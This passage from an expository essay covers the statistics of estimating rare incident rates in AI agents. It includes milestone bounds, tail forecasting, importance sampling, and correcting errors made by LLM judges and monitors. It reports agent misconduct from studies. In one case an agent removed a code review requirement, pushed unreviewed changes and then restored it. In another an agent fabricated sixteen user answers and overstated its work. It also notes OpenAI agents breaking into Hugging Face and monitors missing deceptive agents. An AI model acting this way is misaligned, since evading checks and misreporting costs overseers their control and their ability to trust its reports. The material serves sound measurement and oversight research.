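The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For shares of 0.1% and 0.2%, these values give about 23,500 runs per model, or eight times the size of a clean test with a limit of 0.1%. The evaluator would expect about 24 affected runs for one model and 47 for the other. For 0.01% and 0.02%, each model would need about 235,000 runs. Telling 0.1% from 1% takes only about 1,060 runs per model because the difference is much larger.

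These figures assume independent runs. Stevenson gives the usual advice to multiply them by the design effect, which is appropriate here because the comparison is between averages and both models should have some incidents. Stevenson also reports that ρ is typically between 0 and 0.05 for diseases that don't spread between animals, and rarely above 0.4. The minimum of 0.35 for the note-keeping agents suggests that these values are too low for agents.

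Even a small ρ can make the comparison impossible with too few tasks. At ρ = 0.01, a task is worth at most 100 independent runs, however often the evaluator repeats it, so 100 tasks are worth at most 10,000 of the 23,500 needed. With 500 tasks, the evaluator would need 88 runs per task, or 44,000 runs, for each model. Giving both models the same tasks can reduce this number, because a task that raises both models' incident rates equally does not affect the difference between them.

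### From clean steps to a whole task

Some dangerous tasks take so many steps that an agent may never finish one during testing. Evaluators can divide such a task into milestones, start the agent from a prepared state before each milestone, and record whether it passes that milestone. In 2024 Phuong and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra this way. On one task with four milestones, both models failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone.

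In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) use such a record to calculate how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. An attempt here means one try at one milestone. The number depends on how much progress a failed attempt destroys.

1. The agent could have a different success probability at each milestone, but for both extremes below, the calculation uses equal probabilities. Forty failures in a row are compatible with a probability p per attempt for which (1 − p)^40 = 0.025, or 8.8%.
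2. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, which have a probability of p⁴, or about 0.00006. In B attempts there are B − 3 places where such a sequence could start. The chance of completing the task is therefore at most (B − 3) × 0.00006, which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A more exact computer-assisted calculation, which also checks unequal probabilities, extends this to 185.
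3. If the agent keeps all its progress, it needs only four successes in total. Its chance of having them is about 0.8% after 10 attempts and above 1% after 11.

The same forty failures therefore allow 185 attempts if the agent always starts over, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. The difference grows with the number of attempts. For a million attempts and a limit of 0.01%, the evaluator would need about 1,200 failures without a success in the first case and about 16 million in the second. An agent that saves files or takes notes will usually keep some progress, so an evaluator who assumes a full reset could greatly understate the risk.

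Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also prove how to divide the tests when the risk is very small. Some stretches of a task between checkpoints are so short that an agent with enough attempts will almost certainly get through them. The evaluator should run almost no tests on those and divide the tests equally among the milestones in the other stretches. This result holds in the limit, but at a realistic number of attempts the best division can be uneven.

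The guarantee assumes that in real use the agent can't skip a milestone or find another route, and that failures destroy as much progress as they do in the model. Most importantly, it assumes that the agent's chance of passing a milestone is never higher than in the test, whatever has happened before. An agent that learns from its failures would violate this condition, and so might one that reaches a milestone in a better position than the evaluators prepared. The milestone tests don't check any of these assumptions. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Højmark and colleagues, which found that estimates based on milestones can understate how often agents complete whole tasks.

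The bound also fails if a single cause affects all attempts in a campaign, meaning one series of attempts at the whole task. Suppose that in some campaigns the agent finds an approach that gets it past every milestone, and in the others it never passes any. If each of the forty tests was a fresh start, the failures show only that at most 8.8% of campaigns are of the successful kind. The agent could then complete the task in four attempts with a probability of up to 8.8%, although the model that excludes such a cause puts the risk below 1% even for ten attempts with all progress kept. Testing whole campaigns avoids the assumption that there is no such cause, but it would take 368 independent campaigns without a success to show, at the same confidence, that at most 1% succeed.

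## Forecasting behaviour too rare to appear in tests

Extrapolation and importance sampling can estimate a one-in-a-million rate from far fewer runs than the three million that a direct test needs. To extrapolate, an evaluator measures how likely the behaviour is on each test task, then uses the highest of these probabilities to predict how high the probability would reach across a larger number of tasks. In importance sampling, the evaluator samples from a version of the model altered to misbehave often, then corrects the estimate for the alteration. Researchers have tested both methods mainly on single answers from language models, where a query corresponds to an agent's task and an answer to a run.

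### Why the average rate is not enough

Suppose one query in 10,000 is dangerous, meaning that it triggers a harmful answer 10% of the time, and the rest almost never do. The average rate is then 1 in 100,000. A test of 1,000 random queries has a 90% chance (0.9999^1,000) of including no dangerous query and only about a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer. But a service that handles ten million queries a day from the same mix would give about 100 harmful answers daily. A user who repeats a dangerous query ten times has a 65% chance of getting a harmful answer, compared with 0.01% if every query had the average rate.

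Real models' rates of harmful answers also vary greatly from query to query. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. When Llama-3.1-8B always output the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Rates also varied with wording. For one question about spreading xenophobia, they estimated that Phi-4 would answer harmfully less than once in a million times, but for the worst of 25 paraphrases the estimate was 19%.

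### Extrapolating from the highest probabilities

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability, p, as the probability that the query produces the behaviour. It defines Q(n) as the value of p that one query in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest p to expect among n queries. A test of 1,000 queries can estimate Q(1,000) but not Q(100,000), so the paper extrapolates from smaller n to larger n.

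They rely on extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum approaches one of three standard distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the Gumbel distribution once they convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. The logarithm of the share of queries above a high score then follows a straight line:

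ln P(score > ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative.

They fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to 1/n gives the forecast:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, and Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

For example:

1. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest p is 1 in 10,000 and the tenth highest is 1 in a million. The other eight lie on the line between them.
2. Going from the top 1 in 100 queries to the top 1 in 1,000 therefore changes ln p from −13.8 to −9.2, which is two thirds as large.
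3. On a straight line, every further tenfold increase in n multiplies ln p by two thirds again. The forecast for Q(n) is 0.2% for 10,000 queries, 1.7% for 100,000 and 6.5% for a million.

The same line gives the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold. Here, about one query in 2.6 million would be above 10%. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of n answers shows the behaviour, which is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the chance that answer i shows it. They draw the pᵢ from the test results and the fitted tail.

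Their misuse tests covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They made forecasts from up to 1,000 queries and checked them against much larger sets. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal model to all the scores. This model extrapolates from typical queries instead of the most dangerous ones. The table converts their average errors from a logarithmic scale into factors.

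| Forecast | Typical error, Gumbel tail | Typical error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 misuse queries | factor of 50 | factor of 230 |
| Share of misuse queries with p above a threshold | factor of 6 | factor of 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer in 10,000 to 500,000 | factor of 19 | factor of 330 |
| Highest p for a misaligned choice in multiple-choice questions | factor of 1.1 | factor of 1.3 |

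The forecasts in the first row varied widely in accuracy. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of them were within a factor of ten of the truth, so the rest must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Most of these misses involved very small probabilities, since the average absolute error was below two percentage points. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time.

In most of the misuse tests, the behaviour was one fixed sentence, whose probability a computer can calculate without sampling answers. Jones and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, in which they sampled at least 100 answers to each query and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of only 1.5, but the largest set had 10,000 queries and the probabilities were much higher to begin with.

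The paper acknowledges that the forecast depends heavily on which ten queries happen to score highest, and that a test may be too small to reach the extreme tail. It extrapolates by at most three orders of magnitude, while real services handle billions of queries. It also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution.

In the example with one dangerous query in 10,000, the forecast would usually fail because nine tests in ten would contain only safe queries, and a line fitted to those would not account for a separate group with a 10% failure rate. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* analyses this weakness. The forecast tends to be too high in typical cases, erring on the side of caution, but it can be too low when the test misses a rare type of query with a high failure rate.

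Clustering can also make a forecast look better than it is. Angell and colleagues had 7,725 queries, which were paraphrases of 309 questions. They used a random 30% of the queries to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. Nearly every question had paraphrases in both sets, so the test shows that the method works on new wordings of the same questions. To test it on new questions, they would have to hold out all the paraphrases of some questions.

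### Sampling from a model altered to misbehave

In importance sampling, the evaluator samples N outputs from an altered model and weights each one by how much more or less likely it was under the original. Let f(y) be the probability that the original model produces output y, g(y) the probability that the altered model does, and I(y) = 1 if y contains an incident and 0 otherwise. The estimated incident rate of the original model is

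μ̂ = (1/N) · Σ I(yᵢ) · f(yᵢ)/g(yᵢ).

This estimate is right on average as long as the altered model can produce every incident that the original can. The likely error in a single estimate depends on how evenly the alteration raises the probabilities of the different routes to an incident. The next table covers an invented incident with two routes and a true rate of 1 in 10,000.

| Route | Original model | Altered evenly | Weight | Altered unevenly | Weight |
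|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.002% | 10% | 0.0002 | 50% | 0.00004 |
| B | 0.008% | 40% | 0.0002 | 0.001% | 8 |

With the even alteration, 1,000 samples contain about 500 incidents, each with a weight of 0.0002. The estimate is 500 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.01%, which is correct, with a standard error of about 3% of that value. Sampling the original model directly would require ten million outputs for the same precision.

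The uneven alteration again produces about 500 incidents, but 99% of the time they all come from route A. The estimate is then 500 × 0.00004/1,000 = 0.002%, which is five times too low. In the other 1% of cases, route B appears and its weight of 8 makes the estimate about 80 times too high. The average over many repetitions is still correct, but an evaluator normally makes only one estimate. The uneven alteration is less precise than sampling the original model directly, and an evaluator can't tell this from a typical sample, because all 500 incidents have the same small weight.

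Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, try to produce an even alteration by gradually retraining the model:

1. They sample 128 outputs from the current altered model.
2. They adjust its weights to raise a signal linked to the event. If the event is that a certain word appears, the signal is the word's log-probability, averaged over all positions in the text.
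3. They subtract a penalty for departing from the original model, and strengthen it when the importance weights become too uneven.
4. After 300 rounds, they freeze the altered model and use fresh samples for the estimate.

The method can start without an example of the event. Yang and colleagues tested it on 319 events whose probabilities they could also estimate in other ways, mostly a particular word appearing in 10 to 50 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). For GPT-2 Small and events with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 10 million, 128 samples were typically enough for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of 15 of the truth. In one comparison with 50-token texts, getting an estimate within a factor of ten took about 37 minutes of computing, including the retraining, while direct sampling would have taken 25 days.

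The savings were smaller for more complicated events. For three words that could appear in any order, the largest saving was 11-fold, partly because these events were less rare. For common events, the method used more compute than direct sampling because it required retraining. Gemma-2, the larger of the two models, also needed about four times as many samples as GPT-2 Small for the same accuracy on rare words. It has only 2.6 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about the models behind current agents.

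### When the altered model misses a route

Yang and colleagues warn that the observed weights cannot prove the altered model covers routes it has not yet taken. The training signal is a likely source of such gaps. In their example, an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes data, and they suggest rewarding the delete command. This also rewards harmless attempts to delete data without the permissions, but those attempts only waste samples. However, if the agent could also destroy data by overwriting it, the retraining might leave that route as rare as before, and the estimate would usually omit it.

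In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) address this problem for generated code. They compare a model before and after safety training, then reverse and exaggerate the change until failures become common. From one batch of samples, they measure the failure rate and how quickly it changes as the exaggeration increases, then extrapolate back to the original models. In 37 of 41 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct measurement. Reweighting the same samples was more accurate for short expressions that could fail in only one way, but for longer functions that could fail in several ways, it sometimes produced large errors that extrapolation avoided.

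Extrapolation can also miss some of the ways a behaviour can arise. A reader commenting on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, which describes a similar method, gives the example of a model that rarely insults users. If the alteration makes "numbskull" more common but not "buffoon", the extrapolated rate of insults leaves out those that use "buffoon".

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare events without altering the model in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They pause partly written answers and devote more of the sampling to those whose internal activations suggest that the event is near. Using this method with an agent would require copying the whole environment at each pause, and it would help little with incidents that give no early sign.

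### What changes with long agent runs

An agent's incident has no fixed wording, so an evaluator who wants elicitation probabilities has to run each task many times. Running 1,000 tasks 100 times each takes 100,000 runs, yet a task with no incident in 100 runs could still have an incident rate of up to 3%. Such a task also has no usable score, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. With the same budget, the evaluator could run 100,000 different tasks once each. If one task in 10,000 were dangerous and caused an incident in 10% of runs, the evaluator would see one incident on average with either design. But they would see none at least 90% of the time if they repeated tasks, compared with 37% of the time if they ran each task once. Jones and colleagues suggest saving runs by stopping early on tasks that are unlikely to rank among the top ten.

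Importance sampling has a different problem with long outputs. An output's weight is the product of the probability ratios for every token the model generated, so small differences accumulate. If the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, 100,000 samples of 50 tokens each are equivalent to about 61,000 equally weighted samples. At 1,000 tokens each, they are equivalent to about five. An agent often generates far more than 1,000 tokens in one run.

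Text that the agent reads, such as files and tool results, adds no factors to the product if the environment responds to both models the same way. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns but did not test it. They also describe limiting the product by using the altered model only for the first part of an answer and the original for the rest. An evaluator could similarly alter the agent only at a decisive step, but would then miss incidents that begin elsewhere. Both versions require access to the model's token probabilities, and usually to its weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have.

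Both methods estimate rates for runs in isolation, but one run can affect later ones, as in AISI's exercise. Suppose 100,000 runs happen in sequence, each with a one in a million chance of an incident. The chance of at least one incident is 9.5%, and the expected number is 0.1. If the first incident leaves behind something that raises the chance to 1% for every later run, the chance of at least one incident is still 9.5%, but the expected number rises to about 48. A forecast that ignores this effect can therefore get the chance of any incident right but greatly underestimate the number of incidents. If harmless runs also leave behind things that make later incidents more likely, such as passwords, the 9.5% is too low as well.

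A change in tasks can invalidate a forecast even if the model stays the same. If a new customer's work raises the share of dangerous tasks from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the average incident rate rises from 0.001% to 0.1%. An evaluator who has measured the rate for each type of task can recalculate the average for the new mix, but not for types the test never included. People who want the agent to misbehave will also look for the tasks where it does, so their requests won't resemble a random sample.

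Jones and colleagues propose updating the forecast during deployment, using the highest elicitation probabilities among real queries. For an agent, this would require rerunning real tasks many times in a copy of the original environment, including anything other agents had left there.

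## Misconduct rates in 8,600 real coding sessions

Records of real use show what agents do on the tasks people actually give them, so there is no need to forecast the mix of tasks. When there are thousands of long transcripts, another language model usually searches them for incidents. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), by Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour, covers 8,600 coding sessions in which a developer gives an agent one request after another. More than half of the sessions came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest came from Transluce's own work. Each session counts as one run here, although it may contain several tasks.

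Transluce looked for two kinds of misconduct. Monitor evasion means the agent weakens a check on its work without the user's permission, for example by skipping a required review. Overselling means the agent describes its work as more complete or better tested than the evidence supports. A case was severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. In one severe case, an agent removed the review requirement protecting a project's main code, added its own unreviewed changes, and then restored the requirement.

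| | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion, all cases | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Overselling, all cases | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |

The percentages refer to 4,990 SWE-chat sessions for monitor evasion and 4,788 for overselling, and to about 3,600 of Transluce's own sessions for each.

### The judge and the checks on it

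The judge, Claude Opus 5, read each transcript with a written rubric. It recorded whether the behaviour was present, whether that was a close call, and whether the case was severe. Transluce developed the rubrics in three steps:

1. Claude Fable drafted each rubric from a short description and annotated transcripts, and the researchers rewrote it by hand where necessary.
2. They tried it on 100 random sessions, checked cases that the judge had called severe, compared the verdicts with a small hand-labelled set, and revised the rubric.
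3. GPT-5.6 Sol challenged every severe verdict. It wrote the best case it could that the behaviour was absent, then decided whether to overturn the verdict. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubric again.

These checks mainly remove false alarms. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed only sessions that the judge had already called severe, so it could not find cases the judge had missed. The rubric also requires strong evidence in the transcript before the judge calls a case severe. Transluce found lies by omission harder to catch than active misconduct, because the judge has to check the whole transcript to confirm that something was left out.

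Transluce gives rates for each model but warns against comparing them, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. The judge found monitor evasion in 16.0% of sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and 6.0% with Opus 4.5. If developers with strict review rules preferred Opus 4.6, that model would have had more rules to break. Some samples are also tiny. Haiku 4.5's rate of 25% comes from 36 sessions, with an exact interval of 12% to 42%. A fair comparison would replay the same tasks with every model. Opus 4.6 accounts for 79% of the SWE-chat sessions in the monitor-evasion analysis, so the overall rate mostly reflects that model.

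### What one flag per session leaves out

In one session, a planning tool was supposed to ask the user sixteen questions but returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up all sixteen answers and saved them as the user's decisions. The study counts this as one session with severe overselling, the same as a session with a single false claim.

The 1.9% and 1.8% are therefore shares of runs affected. An evaluator who also wants the number or order of incidents in each run would need the judge to list each act and the step at which it happened.

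The flag also does not show whether the agent had a check to evade. Many coding sessions require no review or test, so the agent has nothing to evade. The judge first lists the checks that apply to the work, and publishing that list for every session would let readers calculate the rate among sessions where evasion was possible. If half the sessions had no such check, that rate would be 3.8% instead of 1.9%.

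### One developer with 41 severe cases

Severe monitor evasion occurred in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions, or about 95 cases, and 41 of these came from one developer's sessions. Transluce suggests that this developer's explicit review rules may explain the high number. Agents in these sessions broke several of the rules, for instance by writing log entries that only independent agents were supposed to write.

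If sessions were independent, the exact 95% interval would be about 1.5% to 2.3%. But sessions by one developer share instructions, habits and often a codebase, so the interval should treat developers as the clusters. The clustered standard error used earlier for the note-keeping agents needs the number of sessions from each developer, and Transluce's chart gives only the number of severe cases. Even so, one developer's contribution sets a minimum. If this developer supplied m sessions, an average rate would predict 0.019m cases, and

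SE ≥ |41 − 0.019m| / 4,990.

| Sessions from this developer | Smallest possible 95% margin | Rate among all other developers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±1.5 percentage points | 1.1% |
| 500 | ±1.2 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | ±0.9 | 1.4% |

If sessions were independent, the margin would be ±0.4 points. With 500 sessions from this developer, the interval would be at least 0.7% to 3.1%. A symmetric margin is only approximate when one developer supplies so many cases. Resampling whole developers would be better, although about 37% of the resamples would leave this one out and give a rate near the last column of the table. An evaluator should report the rate with and without this developer, since a reader whose team has strict review rules may care more about the higher rate.

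The recalculation requires knowing the developer, repository (the store that holds a project's code), model and verdict for every session, including those without misconduct. SWE-chat is public and Transluce has released its raw data, so other researchers could attempt it. They would first have to account for the missing cases, since the chart assigns only 76 of the roughly 95 cases to named developers.

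The contrast with Transluce's own sessions also suggests that circumstances matter a great deal. The rate of severe cases there rounds to 0.0%, which means at most one case in 3,671 sessions, although all of these sessions come from a single organisation.

### Sessions in the same codebase

Incidents also cluster by codebase. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions (5,785 of them from SWE-chat) across 1,639 repositories. They counted a session as misaligned if the developer visibly corrected or objected to something the agent did. This threshold is much lower than severe misconduct, and in 90.5% of the episodes the only harm was extra effort and lost trust. A session was misaligned with probability 0.519 if the previous session in the same repository was misaligned, and 0.336 if it was not.

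For a yes-or-no outcome with a steady rate, the correlation between neighbouring observations is the difference between these two probabilities, here 0.183. How much this widens the interval depends on how quickly the correlation fades as sessions get further apart. If each session depended only on the one before it, the design effect in a long series would be (1 + 0.183)/(1 − 0.183), or about 1.4. If some repositories are permanently more prone to misalignment, all sessions in a repository could be equally correlated, however far apart they are.

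The second possibility would greatly reduce the information in SWE-chat, because its repositories differ so much in size. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-chat* that about 16% of the dataset's almost 18,000 sessions come from one repository, which belongs to Entire, the company whose software records the sessions. When clusters differ in size, the m in the design effect becomes Σm²/Σm, the average size of the cluster to which a random session belongs. The Entire repository alone brings this to about 460. The design effect would be at least 1 + 459 × 0.183 ≈ 85, and the whole dataset would hold as much information as about 210 independent sessions. The correlation of 0.183 comes from a broader set of repositories and a milder kind of failure, so this calculation is only a warning. Analysts could find out which possibility holds by measuring how the correlation changes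 as sessions get further apart.

Developers can work in several repositories and share them with other developers. To account for clustering by both developer and repository, an analyst can add the variance estimates clustered by each, then subtract the estimate clustered by developer-repository pair so that the overlap isn't counted twice.

None of this corrects for selection bias. SWE-chat includes only developers who chose to publish their sessions, and it leaves out private company code. It grew from 205 repositories in April 2026 to 707 in September, which helps with clustering but not with self-selection. Baumann and colleagues note that a session never reaches the dataset if the developer abandons all of the agent's work. Some of the worst sessions may therefore be missing.

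### Correcting for the judge's errors

The calculations so far treat every flag as correct. A judge has two error rates that matter here. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of affected sessions that it flags, and its false alarm rate, f, is the share of unaffected sessions that it flags. Suppose s is 90%, f is 1% and the true rate is 0.1%. In 10,000 sessions:

1. Ten are affected, and the judge flags nine of them.
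2. The other 9,990 are unaffected, and the judge flags about 100 of them.
3. Of the 109 flags, nine are real, or about 8%.

An evaluator who took the flags at face value would report a rate of 1.1%, eleven times too high. If θ is the true rate, the expected share of flagged sessions is

q = sθ + f(1 − θ),

and solving for θ gives the corrected rate:

θ = (q − f)/(s − f).

In the example, the formula gives (1.089% − 1%)/(90% − 1%) = 0.1%, which is the true rate. Transluce does not publish its judge's sensitivity (s) or false-positive rate (f), so the next table applies the formula to the 1.9% figure with an assumed sensitivity of 90%.

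| Assumed false alarm rate | Corrected rate of severe monitor evasion | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.1% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1.6% | 74% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 48% |
| 1.9% | 0% | 0% |

A small uncertainty about f therefore matters more than a large one about s. If the estimates of q, s and f are independent, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

(Var(q) + θ²·Var(s) + (1 − θ)²·Var(f)) / (s − f)².

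For rare incidents θ² is tiny, so errors in s barely affect the corrected rate, while errors in f carry over to it almost fully. Suppose an evaluator estimates f at 1% from 1,000 unaffected sessions. The corrected rate of 1.0% then has a margin of about 0.8 percentage points if sessions are independent. For 500 sessions from the developer with 41 cases, the standard error of q is at least 0.63 points. At that minimum, the margin grows to about 1.5 points and the interval includes zero.

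Checking a few random sessions by hand cannot solve this. If the judge raised no false alarms in 100 unaffected sessions, f could still be as high as 3%, more than the whole flagged share. It is more efficient to read all 95 flagged sessions and a sample of the rest. If v is the share of flagged sessions that are real, and r is the share of unflagged sessions in which the judge missed an incident, then

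θ = qv + (1 − q)r.

If all 95 flagged cases proved real and a random sample of 500 unflagged sessions contained no missed case, the rate in these sessions would be between 1.9% and about 2.5%. Reviewers could probably find missed cases faster by reading more of the 12.8% of sessions in which the judge found evasion but did not call it severe. To estimate the overall rate, they would then need to weight each group's results by its share of all sessions.

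Severity may be especially hard to judge. Tang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to rate how much damage each episode did. Its ratings matched the experts' agreed answer in 64% of 100 cases, and the two experts had initially agreed with each other in only 71%. A first pass can also produce many false alarms. A second pass by the same model rejected 46% of the 29,896 episodes that the first had found. Two experts then read 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine (95% interval 89% to 96%), but this figure doesn't measure how many genuine episodes the second pass rejected.

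The judge's errors can also cluster. If it misunderstood the review rules of the developer with 41 cases, many of those flags would be wrong for the same reason. Another difficulty, according to Transluce, is that some users seem to accept a bypass without saying so. Reviewers should therefore check flags from many developers rather than draw them all from one random list.

Measuring sensitivity is harder still because known incidents are scarce. METR (2025) released MALT, a labelled collection of 10,919 agent transcripts, because evaluators lacked public examples for testing their monitors. It includes both behaviour that METR prompted and behaviour that arose naturally. A monitor's sensitivity to prompted misconduct may be a poor guide to its sensitivity to misconduct that an agent hides.

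### Asking the same judge again

Repeating the judge's verdict would be an easy way to remove most false alarms if the judge's errors were independent. With f at 1%, two verdicts would then both wrongly flag an unaffected session once in 10,000 times. If the evaluator required two flags, 89% of the flagged sessions in the earlier example would contain misconduct, instead of 8%.

However, a judge that misreads a transcript once will probably misread it again. If each verdict has a false-alarm rate f and verdicts on the same session have correlation ρ, the probability of two false alarms is f² + ρf(1 − f). At f = 1% and ρ = 0.8, this is 0.8%, hardly better than the rate for one verdict, and only about 10% of the flags are real.

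A correlation of 0.8 is realistic. It was the median for seven models using a standard prompt in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, the source of the earlier figure that ten verdicts are worth fewer than two independent ones. The models judged whether 250 answers to reasoning questions were correct, ten times each under three different prompts. The study then tested whether a latent class model, which infers the unknown true answer from the pattern of verdicts, could estimate the judges' error rates without human labels.

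The ordinary version assumes that verdicts on the same item are independent once the true answer is fixed. When a judge gives the same wrong verdict ten times, this version treats the agreement as evidence of accuracy. It underestimated the total error in all 42 settings, and its 95% intervals for the false alarm rate never contained the value calculated from human labels. The beta-binomial version lets the chance of a positive verdict vary between items with the same true answer. Its intervals contained the human-label value in 19 of 21 settings on the 150 items with a nearly even mix of right and wrong answers, but in only 12 of 21 on the harder set, mostly because some judges accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones.

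Human labels helped more than repetition. Where the judge did better than chance, labelling 10% of the items reduced the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 12 percentage points to 3. But correct answers were common in these items, at between 24% and 49%. If an incident occurs in one session in 1,000, a random 10% of 250 sessions would usually contain no example.

A different model used as a second judge, such as the GPT-5.6 Sol that Transluce used, may make different mistakes. Its errors still won't be fully independent of the first judge's, because both models read the same transcript. If the user authorised a bypass outside that transcript, both could wrongly report misconduct.

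### OpenAI's thousand alerts

OpenAI applies the same approach on a much larger scale to the coding agents its own staff use. In March 2026 it reported that a monitor based on GPT-5.4 Thinking covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic and had reviewed tens of millions of trajectories, including the agents' reasoning. The monitor had raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and none of the highest severity.

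Unlike public incident databases, these figures have a denominator, although a vague one. If the total was 20 million, the monitor raised a moderate alert in about one trajectory in 20,000, or 0.005%. The false alarm rate at this level, f, therefore cannot be much higher than 0.005%, and sθ, the rate of real incidents that the monitor caught, cannot exceed it. The rate of all real incidents, θ, could be as high as 0.005% divided by s, which is 0.0056% if the monitor catches 90% of them and 0.5% if it catches 1%.

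The monitor would have to miss more than 99.7% of cases for OpenAI's true rate to match the 1.9% in SWE-chat. Most of the gap more likely comes from differences in what counts as severe, who was using the agents, and what they were using them for. The two figures can't be used to check each other until someone applies the same rubric to both sets of records.

The monitor raised no alerts at the highest level, which gives a bound that looks tighter. If the 20 million trajectories are independent, the rule of three puts the rate of such alerts below one in 6.7 million. To bound the rate of actual incidents, that figure must be divided by the monitor's sensitivity to the most serious misconduct, which is largely unknown. OpenAI said that the monitor had caught everything employees reported on their own, but employees mostly report what they can see. Deliberate tests can measure sensitivity to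 attacks the testers thought of. An agent that deceives both its users and the monitor would not appear in either comparison.

The trajectories are not independent either, because they share a monitor, a company and a small number of models, and one automated job can produce thousands of them. The figures also stop in March and cover only coding traffic, so even a correct bound for that traffic would not have applied to later models or to other kinds of work, such as the internal testing in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

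## The rotavirus vaccine withdrawal of 1999

Transluce could count the sessions it searched, but many agent incidents become public as single reports, with no count of the runs that went well. Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for adverse effects, has long worked with such reports. One of its best-known successes concerns RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. US regulators licensed the vaccine in August 1998. Less than eleven months later, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised doctors to stop giving it because it seemed to cause intussusception, an obstruction in which one part of the bowel folds into another.

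### Six cases in trials and fifteen reports

CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999) reports that in trials before licensing, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants had an intussusception, compared with one of 4,633 in the control groups. If the vaccine had no effect, at least five of the six cases would still fall in the larger, vaccinated group 39% of the time. The exact 95% interval for the relative risk is 0.3 to 109. But three of the five cases came six or seven days after a dose, so the package insert listed intussusception as a possible reaction and CDC's advisers asked for monitoring.

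The monitoring relied largely on the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive, and doctors and parents can report too. In the previous eight years VAERS had received four reports of intussusception after other vaccines. By early July 1999 it had 15 after RotaShield. CDC compared the reports with the number to expect by chance:

1. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses by June. One week of observation after each dose makes about 28,800 infant-years.
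2. Before the vaccine existed, New York hospitals admitted 51 infants with intussusception per 100,000 infant-years. At that rate, about 15 cases would occur in those weeks by coincidence.
3. VAERS had 11 such cases among infants vaccinated before June.

The count was therefore lower than chance alone would produce, but doctors don't report every case. If they reported half, which was a later estimate, chance would produce about seven reports, and 11 or more would occur 12% of the time. The timing was more suspicious, since 12 of the 15 infants fell ill within a week of a dose. Even that was not proof, because doctors are more likely to report an illness that starts days after a vaccine than one that starts months after.

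CDC then turned to hospital records, which allowed it to calculate rates. In the week after a dose, the rate was 314 per 100,000 infant-years at a large Californian health plan and 292 in Minnesota. The number of doses implies that these similar rates come from only one case and three cases respectively, with exact intervals of 8 to 1,747 and 60 to 855. CDC acknowledged that neither study was conclusive but recommended postponing vaccination. The next rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country, so waiting for better data would do little harm.

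CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* (2004) describes the studies that followed. One compared 429 infants who had intussusception with 1,763 matched controls and found that the risk was 37 times as high three to seven days after the first dose (95% interval 12.6 to 110.1). Another followed 463,277 children and found a ratio of 30 (8.8 to 104.9). The extra risk was one case per 5,000 to 11,000 vaccinated infants. Trials with 10,054 vaccinated infants could not establish it because they would have had only one or two extra cases. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999.

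By the end of 1999 VAERS had 112 reports, seven times as many as in July, although vaccination had largely stopped. Most of the new reports probably concerned earlier illnesses that nobody had reported until the publicity. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) describes the related problem of surveillance bias, in which closer observation of one group makes its adverse events easier to detect. Agents under closer observation will likewise have more recorded incidents.

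### Sizing the next trials

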